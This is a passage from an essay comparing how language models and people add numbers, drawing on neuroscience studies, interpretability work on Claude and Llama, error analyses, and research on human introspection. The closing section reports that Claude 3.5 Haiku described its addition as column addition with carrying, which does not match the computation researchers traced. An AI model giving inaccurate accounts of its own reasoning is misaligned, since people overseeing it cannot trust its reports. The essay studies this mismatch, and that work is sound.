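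An area can also be active during a task without contributing to the answer. Researchers can check whether it contributes by interfering with it with magnetic pulses or weak electric currents applied to the head. *Probing Our Built-in Calculator* (Fresnoza and Ischebeck, 2024) reviewed 37 such studies of arithmetic, with 1,219 participants, to evaluate three assumptions of the model.

- The intraparietal sulcus represents magnitude and takes part in calculations such as subtraction. The results broadly supported this.
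- The left angular gyrus retrieves memorised facts. The results were too mixed to support this.
- The posterior superior parietal lobule carries out spatial operations on a mental number line. There was little support for this, but only two of the studies had targeted the area.

Some results for the intraparietal sulcus also fit the model poorly. In one experiment, magnetic pulses there slowed 10 people's one-digit multiplication as well as their subtraction, although multiplication is supposed to bypass this area. In another, pulses to areas bordering the left intraparietal sulcus slowed 14 people's two-digit addition, with sums like 36 + 59. Neither experiment included a control task, so the pulses may have disrupted attention rather than arithmetic.

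Duricy and colleagues gathered 27 published cases of people with damage to the left parietal lobe. Those whose damage included the intraparietal sulcus had trouble with approximation significantly more often than the others, but the researchers found no such link for exact calculation. This fits the idea of a magnitude code in that area, but not the idea that all work with numbers depends on it. The finding also contrasts with the stimulation studies, in which interfering with the area slowed exact calculation. Perhaps the area helps with exact calculation but isn't essential, or the undamaged right hemisphere compensated.

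In *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025) tested 104 people who had had left-hemisphere strokes. People with low scores for exact number skills tended to have damage in a region that includes frontal and temporal areas important for language. This link disappeared when the researchers accounted for the severity of each person's language impairment. Poor approximation had no clear relationship with language impairment. It was associated with damage to the intraparietal sulcus and several other areas, but none of these results survived the stricter statistical correction, so the location is tentative.

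The two measures also limit what the study shows about sums. The exact score combined calculation with recognising and writing numerals, which may exaggerate the role of language in calculation. Duricy and colleagues cite research in which language areas were less active when people added numbers to a two-digit total than when they rested, and they attribute the difference from their own results to their broader set of tasks. For the approximation score, people judged which of two clouds had more dots, which is quite different from estimating 36 + 59.

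*Arithmetic Memory Is Modality Specific* (Myers and Szücs, 2015) reports that earlier fMRI studies found more activity in the intraparietal sulcus when people approximated than when they calculated exactly, even when both tasks were equally difficult. The two kinds of calculation therefore seem to rely on partly different brain areas. But these studies compared separate tasks, so they don't show that a person also estimates the total while working out an exact sum.

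### Carrying in the brain scanner

Klein and colleagues looked for two parts of the carry effect in the scans from their imaging experiment. The categorical part is whether an addition problem needs a carry. The continuous part is the size of the units digits' sum, from 3 in 31 + 52 to 17 in 28 + 49.

Klein and colleagues found that the need to carry was associated with activity in part of Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe best known for its role in speech, and in the left caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. They suggest that the activity in Broca's area reflects the effort of keeping the carried 1 in mind. Larger sums of the units digits were associated with activity in the intraparietal sulcus on both sides of the brain, which they interpret as processing of the digits' size and place value. If they are right, people who carry also process how large the digits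 are, which the column addition procedure does not require.

The division between the two parts is less clear than this suggests. Broca's area also became more active as the units sum increased. In a direct comparison, one part of Broca's area responded more to the carry and a neighbouring part more to the units sum. The two factors are hard to separate because they are highly correlated (0.86). The researchers also used a lenient statistical threshold for these results and did not correct for the many places in the brain they tested, so some of the activity may be due to chance.

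Even with better statistics, the experiment could not have shown the order of the steps. The scanner took 2.8 seconds for each image of the brain, and the analysis left out answers that took longer than 3.5 seconds, so each sum analysed was covered by only one or two images.

### The order of activity

Doctors implant electrodes inside the skulls of some people with epilepsy to find where seizures start, and these electrodes can track brain activity on a scale of milliseconds. Kalinova, Kerkova and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal order of activations and interactions during arithmetic calculations*, recorded from 20 such patients while they solved problems such as 8 − 3 + 2. Each number and sign appeared on its own for about a second, and at the end the patients accepted or rejected a proposed answer. The patients only had to recognise the first number, but they had to both recognise the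 second and third numbers and calculate with them.

After the first number, activity peaked in visual areas at the back and underside of the brain, and then in the parietal lobe. After the second and third numbers, activity also peaked in areas for touch and movement and in the frontal lobe. Activity in the intraparietal sulcus increased as the problem went on. The researchers suggest that the frontal activity reflects the growing demands on attention and memory.

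The order of brain areas is different from the order of steps in a calculation. Visual areas would come first under any method of adding, because the numbers appeared on a screen. The task also imposed an order, because people had to see the last number before they could add it. The researchers compared calculating with looking at a star on the screen, rather than with another mental task, so some of the activity may come from reading or remembering.

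A more specific comparison uses only the harder problems. The running total passes 50 when the patient adds the second number in 45 + 6 + 3, but at the third in 45 + 3 + 6. Of the 18 regions examined, only the intraparietal sulcus was more active when the total crossed a ten. This partly matches the scans by Klein and colleagues, in which frontal areas also responded to carrying. The comparison has the same ambiguity, because adding 6 to 45 involves a larger units sum than adding 3. Only four of the 20 patients had electrodes in the intraparietal sulcus.

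The easier problems came in four formats: digits, number words, dice patterns and pictures of fingers. In the intraparietal sulcus, activity rose and fell in almost the same way for all four, with a correlation of 0.93. Kalinova and colleagues see this as support for an abstract code that doesn't depend on how a number looks. Contrary to their expectation based on the visual digit code, an area on the underside of the brain didn't respond more strongly to digits than to the other formats.

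However, similar amounts of activity can come from different neurons. *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers* (2018) reports that separate groups of neurons respond to dots and to numerals, although these neurons were in the medial temporal lobe, an area important for memory. Behavioural evidence also counts against a single code. Myers and Szücs showed people one number, then a second, and asked them to check the sum. When the second number was a digit, answer times depended on whether the first number, which had already disappeared, had been a digit or a word. This is hard to explain if people convert every number into a common code before adding. The format may even affect the method people use. In earlier experiments that Myers and Szücs review, people said they recalled answers more often for sums in digits and worked them out more often for sums in words.

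Kalinova and colleagues also suspect that their patients mostly calculated the answers rather than recalling them, because areas associated with recall, including the angular gyrus, were not very active. That would conflict with behavioural evidence that adults recall most small sums. But their inference assumes that the angular gyrus retrieves facts, which the stimulation studies did not support. The researchers add that showing the numbers one at a time may have discouraged recall.

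### Neurons for plus and minus

In *Neuronal codes for arithmetic rule processing in the human brain*, Kutter, Boström and colleagues (2022) used electrodes that can detect the activity of individual neurons to record 585 neurons in the medial temporal lobes of nine patients. The patients saw a number from 1 to 5, then an instruction to add or subtract, then a number from 0 to 5.

While the patients waited for the second number, 31 of the neurons (5.3%) responded specifically to the operation, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Some were more active for addition and others for subtraction, whether the instruction was a sign or a word.

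When the second number appeared and the patients could begin to calculate, the share of these neurons fell to the level expected by chance. But a computer program could still tell addition from subtraction until the end of the trial, using the combined activity of neurons in the hippocampus. In the neighbouring parahippocampal cortex, the neurons that carried this information changed from moment to moment.

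These results show that the brain keeps track of which operation to perform, but they don't show how it gets the answer, because a patient would have to remember to add 3 and 2 whether she then counted up from 3 or recalled the sum.

### Looking for circles in the brain

GPT-J and Llama represent numbers partly as positions on circles, but number neurons in the brain behave differently. *The Calculating Brain* (Nieder, 2025) describes neurons in monkeys and people that each respond most strongly to a particular quantity. A neuron tuned to four items responds less to three or five, and less still to quantities further away. Neurons tuned to larger quantities are less selective, as a magnitude code requires.

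In a periodic code with a period of 10, a neuron that responded to 4 would respond again to 14 and 24. But the human recordings that Nieder describes used only one to five dots, too few for a cycle of 5 or 10 to repeat. The recordings are good evidence for a magnitude code, but they can't rule out a periodic code alongside it.

The brain has a periodic code for location. According to *The GridCAT*, which introduces software for analysing this code, a neuron called a place cell is active in a single part of a rat's surroundings, whereas a grid cell is active in many. The places where a grid cell is active form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Neighbouring grid cells have patterns with the same spacing and orientation.

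This repetition produces the doughnut shape that Scott Alexander compared with Claude's helix. Suppose the pattern repeats every 50 centimetres. Each time the rat walks that far along one axis of the grid, the whole group of cells returns to the same state, so the rat's position along that axis corresponds to a point on a circle. Its position along a second axis corresponds to a point on another circle, and combining the two circles gives the surface of a doughnut, or torus. The group's state is the same at matching positions in every repeat of the pattern, just as 36 and 96 share a point on a circle of period 10. Groups with other spacings can help to resolve the ambiguity.

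The parallel with arithmetic may go further. Neuroscientists think grid cells help an animal keep track of its position by adding up its movements. On a circle, adding a movement means turning through an angle, which is how the Clock method adds numbers, so a brain could plausibly add with circles. But a code for location is not evidence about number, because a brain can represent the two differently. Grid cells also don't suggest arithmetic in base 10, since rats have them and the spacing of a grid has no connection with tens.

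The evidence from people is also less direct. *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations* notes that recordings of human grid cells are rare, so researchers usually rely on an fMRI signal. This signal comes from the entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are found in rats. As a person moves through a virtual environment, activity there varies with the direction of movement and peaks every 60 degrees, in line with the axes of a triangular grid. It is still unclear how grid cells would produce this signal.

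Researchers have looked for the same signal when people think about abstract spaces. *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* reports it for a space of concepts, and *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space* reports it for a space of values in a decision task. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* points to a different pattern for vowels, which vary along two acoustic dimensions. Value is the closest of these to number, but the test compares many directions in a two-dimensional space. A number line has only two directions, up and down, so the test can't detect a cycle of 10.

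No published experiment seems to have tested whether people represent numbers with a periodic code, so the question remains open.

It would be hard to test whether people represent a number's last digit as a position on a circle. If brain activity for 36 resembled activity for 46, the cause could be the 6 visible in both numerals. Researchers could avoid this by showing sums such as 17 + 19 and 28 + 18, whose totals end in 6 although no 6 appears on the screen. But a person might still represent that last digit as a numeral. To distinguish the two possibilities, researchers could test whether activity for 39 is more like activity for 70 than for 63. On a circle of period 10, 39 is closer to 70 because 9 and 0 are neighbours, but 39 is closer to 63 in size and shares a digit with it.

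### Telling one method from another

Suppose one person adds 36 and 59 by column addition, and another adds the tens and units separately, starting with the tens. Both have to read the digits, add 6 and 9, and remember an intermediate result. An fMRI scan would probably show much the same areas at work in both people, and electrodes might show those areas becoming active in much the same order. Stimulation would do little to distinguish the two methods, because interfering with a shared area could slow both people down. Brain studies of arithmetic therefore mostly show where and when the brain is active, and seldom show which steps produce the answer, whereas the circuits that researchers trace in language models describe such steps.

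Klein's and Kalinova's teams both averaged their results over many problems and several people. If their participants switched between methods, as the students in Brussels did, the averages would blend several methods and might not describe any of them.

To distinguish the two people, researchers would have to detect the intermediate results. Both people get 15, but only the second gets 80, which comes first. Eger (2016) notes that comparing a numerical task with a non-numerical one reveals only a limited amount about how the brain codes numbers, and that newer fMRI methods, which can distinguish responses to individual numbers, have made progress. Recordings from single neurons are more precise, and researchers have used them to work out which quantity a patient was looking at, though less accurately for numerals than for dots. To follow someone adding 36 and 59, researchers would have to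 detect an 80 or a 15 that never appears on the screen, in the few seconds before the person answers.

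## Model and human arithmetic side by side

### Fair conditions

A comparison between models and people can mislead if the two are tested under different conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a grammar experiment in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

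The most important aid in arithmetic is somewhere to write, so we should compare a model's single forward pass with a person's quick mental answer, and its written reasoning with a person's work on paper. Writing helps models a lot too. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that a transformer, the type of network behind almost all language models, can't solve many step-by-step problems in one forward pass, and that each token it writes extends what it can compute.

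Long sums fall between the two conditions. A model that writes a 20-digit total without working runs a new forward pass for each token, with the digits already written as input, but it has to start with the leftmost digit. A person in the same position would look at two long numbers and write the total from left to right, without being able to change a digit once it was written.

Psychologists rely heavily on response times, but a single forward pass has no useful equivalent because 2 + 3 goes through as many layers as 36 + 59. Researchers instead have to use a model's accuracy, the similarity of its internal states, or the amount of text it writes.

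Comparing models with people also requires choosing a level of detail. The verdicts below are based on the level psychologists use to distinguish human methods: which intermediate results occur, in what order, and which problems are difficult.

| Point | Models | People | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored one-digit facts | Claude looks up the last digit for pairs such as 6 and 9 | Adults recall most one-digit sums | Partial match |
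| Separate digits | The last digit has its own path or circuit | About half of mental sums split tens from units | Match for the units, unclear for the tens |
| Approximate size | Small numbers lie further apart than large ones | Small numbers are easier to tell apart than large ones | Partial match |
| Order of steps | Parallel within a forward pass | Mostly one result after another | Mismatch |
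| Number format | Much the same neurons for symbols, word problems and code, but weaker results for number words | Format affects speed and perhaps method | Partial match |
| Errors | Cluster where a column adds up to 9 or 10 | Become more likely as the units digits get larger | Mismatch |
| Order of learning | Known only for small, specially trained networks | Counting first, then recall | Unknown |

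### Stored facts and separate digits

An adult who adds 6 and 9 usually recalls 15, which gives the last digit and the carry together. Claude's lookup feature for 6 and 9 resembles a stored fact, but it leads only to "a total ending in 5". The ten comes from the path that estimates the whole total.

Llama 3.1 8B may be less like a person in this respect. Its addition module computes 6 + 8 by representing numbers as points on circles, using the same neurons it uses for other sums, so it may not store a separate answer for each pair of digits. Adults also solve some small sums by counting or by making ten first, and none of the studies of Claude or Llama found an equivalent of these methods inside a forward pass.

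There is good evidence that both people and models treat the units digit separately. The students in Brussels split tens from units in about half of their sums, and transplanting the units circuit in Llama 3 8B tends to change only the last digit of the answer. It is less clear whether models also treat the tens digit separately or get it from an estimate of the total.

Models that read numbers one digit at a time may separate columns more thoroughly. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how Qwen3-4B, a small open model of this kind, adds three ten-digit numbers. While the model was writing a digit in the middle of the answer, a simple classifier could read the last digit of that column's sum from the model's final layer with 98.6% accuracy. Column addition requires this digit. In this respect, Qwen3-4B is closer to the textbook procedure than the students who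 rounded 59 to 60 were.

### Approximate size

Under Weber's law, people need a larger gap to tell two large quantities apart than two small ones. Goodfire's link between this law and Llama's imprecise large circles is loose, because neighbouring numbers are equally far apart all the way round a circle.

Circles with longer periods are less precise, because an error of 3.6° covers one number on a circle of period 100 but ten on a circle of period 1,000. A model that relied on longer periods for larger numbers would therefore be less precise about them, roughly as people are. But the largest period that researchers found in Llama's addition module is 100, and the footnote in Goodfire's summary reports no test of the idea.

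*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Weber's law in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B by putting 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into short sentences and measuring the distances between the resulting internal states. In all three models, the distances depended much more on the ratio between two numbers than on their difference, so the states for 10 and 20 were about as far apart as those for 100 and 200. In the Llama layers where the pattern was clearest, ratios explained 83 to 88% of the variation in distance, and differences explained 14 to 32%.

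This resemblance may arise because models and people encounter similar numbers, even if their mechanisms differ. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in web text and found that small ones were far more common. A system with limited capacity benefits from representing common values more precisely, which is also a leading explanation of Weber's law in people and animals. Cacioli didn't train models on text with different number frequencies, so he can't confirm this explanation.

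The resemblance is weaker in the models' behavior. Cacioli asked models which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama answered correctly 75% of the time when the larger quantity was 5% greater, and 89% when it was three times as large. He estimated that Llama needs a difference of about 20% to tell two quantities apart, which is within the human range of 10 to 25%, though his margin of error runs from 4 to 36%. Qwen behaved similarly. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference, even though it spaces numbers the same way internally. On rough calculations, such as comparing 47% of 89 with 38% of 112, the ratio had no meaningful effect on either Llama or Mistral.

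Cacioli also pushed Llama's internal state in the direction that corresponds to larger numbers. At layer 5, this changed the model's answers about four times as much as a push in a random direction. At layer 23, where the spacing between numbers was most human-like, the push had little more effect than a random one. The most human-like spacing may therefore contribute little to comparing numbers, and the experiment doesn't show that it contributes to 36 + 59.

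People are also quicker to say which of two single digits is larger when the digits are far apart, such as 1 and 9 (the distance effect), and when they are small, such as 1 and 2 rather than 8 and 9 (the size effect). *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) looked for both effects in four models, using the similarity of internal states as a substitute for response time. Similar states may be harder to tell apart, but similarity is not a direct measure of response time. The distance effect was almost perfect. The size effect was consistent in BERT, an older model, but in Qwen2.5-Math, which has extra training on mathematics, it appeared only in sentences about which number is greater, not in those about which is smaller.

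### Steps and effort

Claude's two paths run in parallel. People adding in their heads have to hold intermediate results in memory, though they may also do some steps in parallel without noticing. Some steps in a forward pass also happen in order. In Llama, the two numbers reach the last token before the addition module combines them. But nothing in Claude or Llama corresponds to a person getting 80, holding it, getting 15 and then adding the two. This difference mostly disappears when a model writes out its working, because it then also produces one result after another.

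People can also save effort by estimating. Someone tipping 20% on a $61 bill can take 20% of $60 and leave $12. *StreetMath* (Tseng, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do the same, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions about shopping totals, discounts, taxes, unit prices and tips. The models were told to estimate. Each question offered the exact answer, a good approximation within 20% of it, and two worse answers. The five models, which had 3 to 7 billion parameters, were Dream-7B, Falcon-Mamba-7B, Mamba-GPT-3B and two versions of Qwen3-4B.

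All five models chose the exact answer more often than the good approximation. Dream chose the exact answer every time, and Mamba-GPT chose it 459 times and the approximation 174 times. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of counts for the Qwen and Falcon models, but exact answers outnumber good approximations in both. When models did approximate, they usually worked out the exact answer first and then rounded it, which added a step, whereas people round to avoid work.

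This difference in behaviour is real, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the models could write, whereas people usually estimate tips in their heads. Tseng and colleagues relied on the general finding that people avoid mental effort and tested no people themselves. Independent evidence supports that assumption for arithmetic, since having to hold other information in memory impairs estimation less than exact addition. The result concerns written answers, so it doesn't conflict with the rough path in Claude, where an estimate inside a forward pass helps to produce the exact total and saves no computation.

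Tseng and colleagues also argue that models use largely separate parts for exact and approximate arithmetic. When they removed parameters important for exact arithmetic, scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell almost to zero, while StreetMath scores mostly held steady or rose. However, Mamba-GPT picked the good approximation only 17% of the time before any parameters were removed. Random guessing would pick it 25% of the time, so a damaged model could improve its score just by guessing.

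In other respects, the length of a model's written reasoning does track human effort. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compared how much two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, wrote on 168 arithmetic problems with the response times of 60 people. It examined four sources of difficulty, including carries and a third number to add. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the harder kind of problem, which people also took longer to solve. Instructing the models to use more or less effort barely changed how much they wrote about arithmetic. Together with the StreetMath results, this suggests that how much a model writes depends on how hard the exact calculation is, not on how exact the answer has to be. The two studies used different models, though, so this needs a direct test.

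### Symbols, word problems and code

A prompt can present the same sum as 36 + 59, as a story about cookies or as a line of Python. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether models use the heuristic neurons found in earlier work for all three formats. In each of three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked the most important neurons for each format separately, then selected those on all three lists.

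In Llama 3 8B, 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction when the researchers replaced the activity of the other neurons in the later layers with averages. Disabling only the shared neurons made performance fall rapidly, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect. The model therefore uses largely the same neurons for symbols, word problems and code, although only 54% of the shared addition neurons matched exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats.

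The researchers then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction errors. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a common circuit rather than from separate circuits. But the copied activity may already contain the right answer, so the result mainly shows that later layers can use that answer in either format. The failed run could have gone wrong earlier, while the model was working out what to add. That would fit the finding that a stripped-down Llama 3 8B can add but fails on word problems and code.

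The evidence is mixed on whether a model treats "thirty-six" like 36. Hu and colleagues found that digits and number words occupy different regions of a model's internal space but have a similar layout within them. Tseng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal state whether a number was within one of a multiple of ten. With digits, the best classifier for each model was right at least 97% of the time. With number words, the best classifiers for three of the five models were right only 68 to 70% of the time. Three in every ten numbers are within one of a multiple of ten, so a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 70% of the time, and those three classifiers had learned practically nothing.

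Format also affects how people do arithmetic. They report recalling answers more often when sums are written in digits than in words. In Hu and Wang's data, carrying made people reliably slower on problems in digits, but not on problems in words. The length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning followed the same pattern, but the smaller model's did not. This is one of the more detailed resemblances between models and people, though it compares the length of written reasoning with response times and doesn't show what causes the pattern in either.

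### Errors in long sums

Errors are a good test of whether two systems share a method. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of errors by asking models to add two numbers of equal length and write just the answer. They set 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. All became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did far better, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum.

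Two kinds of error accounted for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

- In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. Shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456, so the answer begins 567900.
- In a close-carry error, the model carries a one from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10.

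A person working on paper could make either mistake, but the models' pattern of mistakes is less familiar. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which both appear to process digits in groups of three, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which process digits one at a time, typically shifted it by one. GPT-5, which also processes digits in groups of three, was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so it sometimes did better on longer sums than on shorter ones. A person using column addition has another chance to slip with each extra column, so their accuracy should fall more steadily as the numbers get longer.

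Close-carry errors also differ from forgetting to carry, which should be about as likely when a column adds up to 17 as when it adds up to 10. The models' errors were much more common at totals of 9 and 10 than at others. For some models, errors at different close carries were roughly independent, so if the chance of an error at each one is p, the chance of getting n of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns are close carries, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. With p at 1%, a model would get them all right 86% of the time.

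Wen and colleagues offer an explanation based on how Qwen3-4B anticipates carries as it writes a total from left to right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so together they contribute 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51 to the hundreds column. Rounding this down gives the correct carry, 1. They call the 1.51 the carry potential and propose that the model estimates it with some error, then rounds down. A small error is harmless at 1.51 but can change the carry when the potential is close to a whole number, such as 0.98 or 1.02.

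The model's errors fitted this account fairly well. They were frequent when the carry potential was close to a whole number and rare when it was halfway between two whole numbers, as if the estimate had a typical error of about 0.05. The researchers could also change the digit the model wrote by pushing its final state towards the state for a different carry, and examples near a whole number needed a smaller push. The researchers haven't traced the circuit that produces the estimate.

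This account predicts that the sums hardest for models differ from those hardest for people. In 24 + 37, the units add up to 11, so the carry potential is 1.1. With a typical error of 0.05, the estimate would fall below 1 about 2% of the time, and the model would write 51 instead of 61. In 17 + 39, the units add up to 16, so the carry potential is 1.6 and there is almost no risk of this error. Klein and colleagues found the opposite in people, whose errors and response times both increased with the sum of the units digits. On this account, 36 + 59, at 1.5, is as safe for a model as a sum with a carry can be, but a person should find it fairly hard. These figures are a prediction, because they extend a result about three ten-digit numbers to much shorter sums. Giving models and people the same problems would be an easy way to test it.

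Newer models have replaced all of those that Bie and colleagues tested, and no published study seems to have repeated the experiment on their successors. Recent work on other models suggests that they have difficulty even when they have instructions and space to write. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), models given an explicit rule for adding column by column still became less accurate as the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that when models write out an addition, their accuracy generally falls as the numbers get longer, but doesn't fall steadily as a carry passes through more adjacent columns. People would also make mistakes in 35-digit sums, and neither result includes human figures for comparison.

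Multiplication produces a different pattern. *Close enough?* (2026) found that when two small Qwen3.5 models got the tens digit wrong, it was 12.7 times more likely to be off by an even number than by an odd one. The wrong digit was therefore usually odd or even as it should have been, which would make sense if the models represent whether a digit is odd or even separately from which digit it is, as on a circle of period 2. People use the odd-even rule to reject false products, but that doesn't show that their own mistakes follow it.

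### Order of learning

Two studies present networks that learn arithmetic somewhat as children do. In one, *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single-layer transformer from scratch to add five-digit numbers. It first learned to add pairs of digits, then to use a carry from the column to the right, and finally to handle a carry that causes another carry.

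Qiu and colleagues then tried three changes modelled on human learning: writing the answer from right to left, writing out intermediate steps, and adding layers, which they compare to greater mental capacity. Without any of these, the network got none of its five-digit multiplications right. It reached 80% with intermediate steps alone, 79% with extra layers alone, and 100% with all three. Reversing the digits did not help by itself, and in division it cut the deeper network's accuracy from 65% to 30%, which fits the fact that people do long division from the left.

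The researchers suggest that transformers may share cognitive processes with human learners. But a network can't use carries accurately until it can add digits, so almost any successful learner would learn to add digits first. Working from the right also suits multiplication for any learner, because carries move from right to left. The study measured no human learners, and a one-layer network trained only on sums is very different from a language model that picks up arithmetic from general text.

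*A Small Math Model* (Rahman and Shrager, 2025) describes a small neural network based more closely on how children do arithmetic. It draws on strategy choice theory, which the psychologist Robert Siegler and colleagues developed from the 1980s. According to this theory, children have several ways to solve a problem and choose between them partly by how confident they are of remembering the answer. The network learns to count and to add numbers from 1 to 5. When its confidence in an answer is low, it counts on simulated fingers and then learns from the result.

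The model's use of fingers rose at first, then fell to zero as its recall improved. Its early mistakes were also plausible for a child. For 3 + 4, it tended to answer 3 or 4, which repeats part of the question, or 5, which comes after 4 when counting. If training on addition began too early, the model's weak counting hindered it, though it soon recovered.

These results show that the theory works in a modern neural network, but not that language models learn this way, because Rahman and Shrager gave the network both strategies and the rule for choosing between them. Neither study followed a language model as it learned to add, so the order in which Claude or Llama acquired its methods of addition is unknown.

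### The problem of grain

Whether the two methods are alike depends on how much detail we use to describe them. Combining an estimate with a last digit sounds like something a person could do, but nobody has found a human counterpart to the more detailed description, which involves combining positions on circles. People who accept the same experimental results can therefore make models seem human or alien by choosing how much detail to include.

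Even the coarse resemblance is only a possibility. People can estimate and can work out last digits, but there is little evidence that they normally combine the two to reach an exact total. None of the four strategies identified among the students in Brussels does so. The men in the brain-imaging experiment had trouble rejecting answers that were off by 10, which also counts against estimation.

Intermediate results are a useful level for comparing the methods, because the coarsest descriptions make even two human methods look the same, and a description of individual neurons would make every person look different. The students reached 95 through 80 and 15, through 86 or 89, through 96, or through a 5 and a carried 1. Claude reaches it through "near 92" and "ends in 5", which is different from all of them.

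Researchers need to choose the level before they see the results, for the same reason they need to choose a statistical test in advance. Cacioli, for example, registered his criteria beforehand and required both of his main models to pass. Llama showed human-like discrimination between quantities and Mistral didn't, so he reported that the hypothesis had failed. Qwen, which he added later, passed. If he had set the criteria afterwards, he could have reported that two out of three models follow Weber's law.

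The right level also depends on the purpose. We only need to know that a model and a person can both add to predict whether both will answer 95, but we need to know how the model groups digits and estimates carries to predict which long sums it will get wrong. Quite different mechanisms can produce similar patterns of difficulty, so those patterns don't establish that a model and a person calculate in the same way. Hu and Wang report this objection to research that compares the length of models' reasoning with human response times, and *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) also accepts that such correlations don't establish a connection at the algorithmic level. Even the researchers who first reported the correlation place the resemblance at a higher level than the algorithm.

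The evidence from Brussels shows that people can avoid column addition too, so avoiding it doesn't make Claude's method non-human. But those people may still add differently from Claude.

To show that people add as Claude does, researchers would need evidence of that particular method. For example, they could ask people to add 36 and 59 under time pressure and look at wrong answers that end in 5. Someone who forgets to carry will say 85 and has no particular reason to say 105, while someone who combines the right last digit with a poor estimate of the sum could say either.

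## When the explanation does not match the computation

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, Anthropic's researchers asked it to say briefly how it got that answer. Claude replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). This is a good description of column addition, but not of the parallel paths the researchers had traced.

### What the researchers checked

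The researchers had traced those paths with a bare sum, but to get an explanation they had to hold a short conversation, in which they first asked for the answer in one word. The new wording might have led Claude to add in a different way, in which case its explanation could have been true. So they also traced the 95 in the conversation, and found the same features as before for the two numbers, their combinations and the total.

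This check makes the mismatch hard to dismiss, but it concerns only one sum and one explanation. It also covers only the answer, so it doesn't show why Claude wrote that it had carried a 1.

Claude's explanation is right that the model combines the final 6 with the final 9, but wrong about the procedure as a whole. The researchers found no step that adds 3, 5 and a carried 1.

According to Anthropic's researchers, the mismatch arises because Claude learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, and learned to do them separately. Nothing required the explanations to match the steps Claude uses. The network's design doesn't rule out a match, because attention lets a model use its activity at earlier tokens. Some trace of the estimate could therefore still be available when Claude explains itself.

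This account is plausible but untested. If it is correct, a model trained on text in which people always explain sums by rounding would generate the same explanation for its own sums, however its circuits computed them.

### From a false explanation to an alien mind

Claude's false account of its thinking is evidence that it has a different kind of mind only if people give true accounts of their own thinking. Whether they do is again an empirical question, and psychologists have argued about it for decades.

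The best-known case against trusting people's explanations of their own thinking is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had given an answer, students almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could remember most of them. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

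In another experiment, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked directly.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly have caused it, often using explanations from their culture. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows gave women a job applicant's file and varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The women rated the applicant, then said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgement.

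| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation of the women's reports with the true effects | Correlation of the women's reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The women were accurate about only one judgment, and the outsiders were just as accurate about it. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report shouldn't count as self-awareness unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Claude's explanation fails this test, because anyone who went to school could have written it without knowing anything about Claude.

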